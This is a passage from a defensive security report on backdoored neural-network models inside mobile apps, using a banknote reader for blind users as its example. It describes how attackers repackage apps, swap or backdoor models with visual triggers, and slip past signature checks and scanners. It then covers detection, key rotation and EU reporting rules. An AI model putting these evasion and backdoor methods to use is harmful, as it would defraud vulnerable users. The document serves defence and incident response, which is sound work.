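Verification will make an anonymous repackaged copy harder to spread. Suppose an attacker alters the banknote reader, signs it with a new key and puts it on a website. Once the rule covers direct downloads, the phone will detect that the key does not belong to the registered developer. To install the copy, a victim would have to wait a day and then accept a warning. The attacker could register the copy under a new package name, but would need an identity that passes the check. That identity would give investigators a lead if someone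 reported the app.

A stolen or borrowed identity would also work. A limited account might work too, since 50 devices are enough to cheat a few particular people. The attacker would first have to get each victim's device added to the account.

The rule does very little to protect the bank, which still needs attestation. A fraudster runs the altered app on their own phone, and can either install it from a computer in minutes or wait out the 24 hours.

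A stolen signing key also defeats verification. An attacker can keep the registered package name and sign the altered copy with the registered key, so the phone cannot distinguish it from a genuine release.

Most importantly, verification does not stop an honest developer from unknowingly shipping a bad model. The banknote reader would still pass if its developer had built on a pre-trained model with a backdoor, or if someone had swapped the model on the build machine. Verification also cannot stop malware preinstalled on the phone, because that malware may control the system that makes the check.

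### Whether scanners look at models

The usual tools for analysing apps look for malicious code or behaviour. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two main groups. Static tools read the program's code without running it. Dynamic tools run the app and watch its network traffic, requests to the operating system and memory use.

Both kinds of tool have very little to find in a backdoored model, because it changes neither the app's code nor its network traffic. To detect the backdoor from the model's output, a tool would have to show the trigger to the camera, capture the wrong answer, and identify it as wrong.

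VirusTotal did not flag the altered apps in *DeepPayload* (2021). The researchers had expected this, because most antivirus engines look for features of the code. In a related attack, *MalModel* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hid ordinary malware among a model's weights, and VirusTotal did not detect that either.

VirusTotal shows many engines' verdicts on a file, but a store can also use information VirusTotal lacks, such as the developer's history and the other apps in the store's catalogue. The *DeepPayload* test is also five years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current engines, though doing so would take little effort.

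Some scanners examine models, but they serve people who download models rather than apps. Protect AI, a security company that scans the files on Hugging Face, reported in 2025 that its scanner checks for backdoors in the structure of TensorFlow models. Neither Google nor Apple seems to have announced a similar check for the models inside apps. They may have an undisclosed one, since stores keep much of their review secret so that attackers can't prepare for it. Developers and assessors should still not treat a store's approval as evidence about the model.

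### What a store could check

A store has two advantages over an outside assessor. It holds a copy of every app it has published, so it often has the genuine model to compare with a suspicious one. It can also require developers to supply things that an assessor can only ask for.

| Check | What it could catch | Cost | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with those in similar apps | A repackaged copy with a changed model | Low for hashes, higher for weights | Honest retraining, and apps that one company makes for several customers |
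| Flag unusual branches from input to output | An added branch, even in an original app | Moderate, and the store needs a readable model | Unusual but honest designs |
| Let developers register model hashes | A model swapped on the build machine or during a download | Low for the store, an extra step for every developer | Honest updates whose developer forgot to register the new hash |

**Comparing similar apps.** The store would first look for apps from other developers with nearly the same code, name or icon as the new one, then compare their models with the new app's. If the models' hashes match, the new app may be an unauthorised copy, but its model is unchanged. If the new model has all the old layers with identical weights, plus a few extra layers, someone has probably added a branch. If the layers are the same but the weights differ, the cause could be an attack like BARWM or an honest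 developer who retrained a public model on new photographs.

Comparing hashes takes very little computing time. If a store held all 56,682 AI apps that Li, Dang and colleagues found, each about 27 MB, one computer reading 500 MB per second could hash them in 51 minutes. Comparing weights takes more work, but is needed only for the few apps that closely resemble another.

The store should not apply the same test to ordinary updates. A rule that flagged every changed model would have flagged 46% of the updated AI apps in that study, and most of those flags would be for developers improving their own apps. The test also can't help when the suspicious app is an original, because there is no genuine version to compare it with.

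**Flagging unusual branches.** *DeepPayload* suggests that auditors scan models for strange structures. A program can read the list of layers and trace every route from the input to the output. Many common designs, including MobileNetV2, have short side paths, so having more than one route isn't enough reason to flag a model. It would be better to flag the particular combination that the attack needs: a small network that starts at the input, a step that turns its result into 0 or 1, and a fixed answer that can replace the model's own.

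Some legitimate models would still match the pattern of a backdoored model. For example, a developer may have added a small network that rejects blurred pictures and returns a fixed "try again" answer. This has almost exactly the same structure as the backdoor, so a reviewer would have to ask what the added network is for.

When attacks are rare, even a scanner with a low false alarm rate can flag far more honest apps than tampered ones. Suppose a store checks 50,000 apps with models, of which five have an added branch, and the scanner finds all five but also flags 1% of the honest apps. Only about one in a hundred of the roughly 505 alarms would be real, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 250 hours. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 55 alarms, of which one in eleven would be real, so the review work would be much easier to justify.

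The scanner would miss retrained weights, and an attacker who knew the rule could build the branch from different operations. The scanner also needs to read the model, so the store would have to ask developers who encrypt their models for a readable copy. Some would refuse for fear of theft.

*DeepPayload* also suggests that auditors and inference engine providers consider making models harder to analyse, for instance by adding random connections that do nothing. If many apps contained such models, scanners could no longer treat strange structures as a warning sign. A store that wants to scan models would have to discourage such obfuscation, or accept it only from developers who also submit the original model.

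**Registering model hashes.** A developer could give the store the hash of each approved model, and the store would compare it with the hash of the model in the package. The package's signature already covers that model, so a registered hash adds protection only if it comes from a different machine from the one that builds the app. The developer of the banknote reader could send it from the computer that holds the reference copy. If someone then swapped the model during the build, the hashes would differ and the store could stop the release.

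For models that an app downloads later, the phone's operating system could compare each download with the registched hash, so that developers would not all have to write their own check. *DeepPayload* similarly proposes that inference engines offer model verification as a standard feature. An engine inside the app package would not stop a repackager, who can replace it, but one that belongs to the operating system would be harder to avoid.

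Google's new programming interfaces let developers register apps and signing keys automatically whenever they build a release. Developers could register a model's hash the same way, though Google has not announced a plan for this. The main burden would fall on developers, who would have to register every new model, including separate versions for different regions or types of phone. A store could begin by sending a warning when the hashes differ, and block releases only for developers who ask for it. Models that learn on the phone would need an exception.

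A registered hash cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the model from the start. It also does not stop a repackager with a verified account, who can register the altered model as their own. Comparing the app with similar apps is a better check against that attacker. Stores should probably start with this comparison because they already have the files and need no cooperation from developers.

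## What to do when a tampered copy is found

If a tampered copy of the banknote reader gets past the app stores' checks, the developer will probably first hear about it from users. Suppose six users complain in one month that the app announced a five as a fifty. Every banknote model makes some mistakes, so the developer has to judge whether these look like ordinary errors.

The banknote reader recognises seven euro notes, so it can misread a five in six ways. If each wrong answer were equally likely, the chance that six separate mistakes would all be "fifty" is (1/6)⁶, or about 1 in 47,000. But some wrong answers are more common than others because certain notes look alike, and users are more likely to complain about a costly error. The developer should therefore compare the complaints with the mistakes the model made on fives during testing.

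The location of the mistakes can also help the developer tell a backdoor, which works only where somebody hands over marked notes, from a poor model that makes mistakes everywhere. A blind user may not learn of the mistake until they try to spend the note, perhaps days later in another town, so the developer should ask where they received it. The developer should also ask where they got the app and whether they still have the note, since the trigger may be on it.

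Developers can also search other stores and download sites for their app's name and icon. Many of the copies they find will be harmless, since some sites republish apps. Meng and colleagues got their sample of Google Play apps through one such site, APKPure. Failed attestations give the bank another signal. A single failure means little, but Google's verdict includes the fingerprint of the app's certificate, so many failures with the same unknown fingerprint suggest that an altered copy is circulating.

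### Comparing the copy with the original

The developer needs the package from an affected phone, because a download site may have since replaced the file. They should save the package and note its source and date before asking anyone to remove it. Then they can make four comparisons, starting with the quickest.

| What to compare | What a difference shows | What a match does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
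| Signing certificate | Somebody else signed the copy | A thief used the developer's key |
| Hash of the model file | The file changed, or comes from another release | The app uses a different model, or the approved model has a backdoor |
| Structure of the model | Somebody added or removed layers | Somebody changed the weights |
| Code, label list and other files around the model | The app may treat pictures or answers differently | Malware on the phone interferes while the app runs |

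A genuine app can carry an unfamiliar certificate. Of the 4,196 apps that Meng and colleagues collected, 259 had more than one certificate, though nearly all of these were system components that several phone makers had signed. If the certificate does belong to someone else, the copy is unauthorised, but the copier may only have added advertisements. To check whether the model was changed, the developer should compare its hash with those of the reference copies from every release, since the copier may have started from an old one.

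Testing the copy on a spare phone gives the clearest evidence. If the copy reads the suspicious note as a fifty with the sticker on and a five with it off, while the genuine app reads it as a five both times, the copy has a backdoor. If the test doesn't show this pattern, the copy may still have one, because in the *DeepPayload* photo test the backdoor missed even the best trigger about one time in ten.

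Together, the comparisons usually show how the attacker got in. If the copy is signed with an unknown certificate, someone repackaged the app. If it is signed with the developer's own certificate but the developer never released that version, someone has the signing key or has taken over the store account. If a genuine release contains a model that differs from the reference copy, the developer should suspect the build machine. If everything matches and the genuine app also misreads marked notes, the backdoor was probably already in the model when the developer approved it.

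### Removing a repackaged copy

Android accepts an update only from the same signer, so the developer can't repair a repackaged copy with an update and has to ask the store or website hosting it to take it down. The request should begin with the copied name and the wrong certificate, which a reviewer can check in minutes. If it begins with the backdoor, the reviewer may test the app on an ordinary input, get the right answer and close the case.

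Removing a tampered copy from a store stops new installations but leaves the copy on phones that already have it. The developer should therefore also report the package to Google, because Play Protect can warn people about an installed app, disable it or remove it. The report should include the signing certificate's fingerprint as well as the file's hash, because an attacker can change the hash by altering one byte but has to sign with a new key to change the fingerprint.

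Phones without Google's services don't have Play Protect, so their users depend on the phone maker and on warnings. If the copy runs on iPhones, the developer can ask Apple to revoke the certificate the attacker used to sign it.

### Replacing a stolen signing key

A forged update is easier to undo in one respect because it carries the developer's signature, so a genuine update with a higher version number can replace it. But whoever stole the signing key can then release another forgery with an even higher number, so the developer also has to change the key.

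If Google holds the app signing key and the thief has only the upload key, the developer asks Google to reset the upload key, and users notice nothing. Replacing the app signing key is harder. Since Android 9, a developer can use the old key to sign a record that names a new key as its successor. The next release includes this record and is signed with the new key. A phone with the old version checks the record, accepts the update, and afterwards normally rejects updates signed only with the old key.

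Android 8 and earlier versions ignore the record. Releases for those phones still need the old signature, so the thief's forgeries continue to work there. By default, Google's signing tool applies a new key only on Android 13 and later, so phones with Android 9 to 12 stay on the old key unless the developer changes the setting.

Even on a recent phone, the new key protects only people who install the genuine update first. A phone that has never had the app has no earlier signature to compare, so it will accept a forgery. The thief can also use the old key to authorize a different replacement key. Phones that install a forgery signed this way will reject the developer's next update, and their users will have to delete the app and install the genuine one.

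Developers also have reasons to put off replacing a key. Meng and colleagues note that Google recommends keys that stay valid for at least 25 years, and that apps from one developer may rely on a shared signature to exchange data. After the researchers' warnings, the GitHub projects containing the affected apps' leaked keys were no longer public, but this does not help if somebody has already copied a key.

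### Correcting a bad model or download

If the backdoor came with the pre-trained model, every user of the genuine app has it, but the developer can send them all an update. The quickest fix may be to return to an older model from a different source. Retraining the same model is risky, since the backdoor may survive. The developer now knows the trigger, which they didn't when they first vetted the model, so they can put the sticker on all seven notes and test whether the replacement still reads them correctly.

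The developer should also tell the model's publisher, the platform that hosts it and any other developers known to use it, and give the exact version and hash. If the publisher may have planted the backdoor, the developer should tell the platform first.

If somebody swapped the model on the build machine, the developer should build the next release on a clean machine from the reference copy and replace every key and password that the old machine held.

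The attacker may instead have replaced a file that the app downloads. If the attacker broke into the download server but did not get the manifest's signing key, the bank can restore the genuine files and block the attacker's way in. If the attacker did get the key, the bank has to withdraw both the false manifest and the key, and deliver a new public key in an app update. The update should also restart the version numbering under the new key, because the attacker may have given the false manifest a huge version number to make the app reject every genuine one as too old. Until customers install the update, the bank's server can refuse face checks from older versions of the app.

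### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software on the European market. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. These duties also cover products already on sale, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

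The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists apps among the products the act covers. According to the act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it applies only to products whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The banknote reader works offline, but it takes pictures from the phone's camera and gets updates from a store, so the act probably covers it. A free app is covered if its developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity, but a volunteer's hobby project may not be.

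Developers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is a weakness in the product, and it counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code.

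| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

A developer who becomes aware at ten on Monday morning has to send the early warning by ten on Tuesday and the fuller notification by ten on Thursday. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance, awareness begins when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer complaint can start the reporting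 period. One complaint about a misread note probably isn't enough for reasonable certainty, but it is a reason to start the comparisons at once. The official platform does not record when a developer became aware, so the developer should write down the time and result of each comparison.

The developer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says the report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the developer is based. That team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. A developer outside the EU with no representative, importer or distributor there reports to the team in the member state where the product has the most users. Small and very small companies must also report, but they do not face fines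 for missing the 24-hour deadline.

These deadlines may later become part of a wider reporting system. In October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position on simpler rules for reporting cyber incidents, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The proposal would create a single entry point for incident reports under several laws, and Conventus Law describes this as building on the Cyber Resilience Act's platform. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions had yet to negotiate with each other, so the proposal had not changed the developer's duties.

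### Whether somebody else's copy counts

The act's definitions and reporting articles do not mention copies that outsiders have altered, so the developer has to interpret them.

| What happened | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider repackaged the public app under another key | Probably not | The genuine product and the developer's own systems are unaffected |
| Somebody stole the signing key | Probably, as a severe incident | The thief can send harmful updates to genuine users |
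| Somebody swapped the model on the build machine | Almost certainly, as a severe incident | The attack affected how the developer makes the product |
| A thief used a backdoor in the pre-trained model | Probably, as an exploited vulnerability | The weakness is in the product that the developer supplied |
| The developer found that backdoor in testing, with no sign of use | Probably not | No malicious actor is known to have exploited it |

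According to the act's introduction, severe incidents affect a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that increases the risk to users, such as when an attacker puts malicious code into the channel for security updates. A backdoored model is data, so it may not count as malicious code. But it damages the integrity of the reader's main function, which is enough under the other part of the definition.

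The first row is the most debatable. One could argue that the genuine app has a weakness because it runs with a changed model, and that the attacker exploited this. But a repackager can remove any check for a changed model, so the lack of one may have made no difference. The act also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market as the manufacturer of the modified part, or of the whole product if the change affects its overall security. This supports the view that the altered copy is not the original developer's product, although whoever altered it is unlikely to file the report.

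A developer who is unsure can report voluntarily. Under the act, anyone can report vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses, and the report alone does not increase their liability. Reporting can also help with a bad upstream model, because the CSIRT has to tell a product's manufacturer when someone other than the manufacturer reports an exploited vulnerability in it. The developer of the banknote reader may not know who that manufacturer is.

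### Stores and incident databases

The developer can ask the app store to remove a fake under its rules against impersonation. If the developer's own release was harmful, they should tell the store and ask it to stop offering that version until a new one is ready. A bank may also have to report the incident under financial and data protection law, which have their own procedures.

Reporting to AI incident databases is voluntary. AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, has an entry on the *DeepPayload* experiment that mentions the 54 vulnerable apps but does not name them or list fixes. A user can't tell from it whether their cash reader was affected. An entry about a real attack would be more useful if it included the affected versions, the certificate fingerprint and the hash of the altered model. The developer should leave out the exact trigger until most users have a safe version,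 because other thieves could copy it.

### Reaching the users

For a reportable event, the act requires the developer to tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users what happened and what they can do to protect themselves. If the developer is too slow, the CSIRT may tell them instead. Warning users is also worthwhile when the law doesn't require it.

The banknote reader has no accounts, so its developer has no list of users to contact. People with a repackaged copy don't get the genuine app's updates or messages, and may never visit the official website. Local news, organisations for blind people and the shops where the thefts happened are more likely to reach them.

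The warning has to work with a screen reader, and advice to compare icons or look for a sticker doesn't help someone who can't see them. On many Android phones, the app's settings page names the store that installed it, and a screen reader can read this aloud. If the page names an unfamiliar source, the user should delete the app and search for the genuine one in the official store. The warning should not contain a download link, because attackers can send a convincing fake warning that links to their own copy.

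Until users have a safe app, they need another way to check their money. Euro notes differ in size, and a five is two centimetres shorter than a fifty, so a user can compare a doubtful note with a known one. They can also ask somebody they trust. Anyone who has lost money should keep the note and the phone as they are until the police or the developer has examined them.
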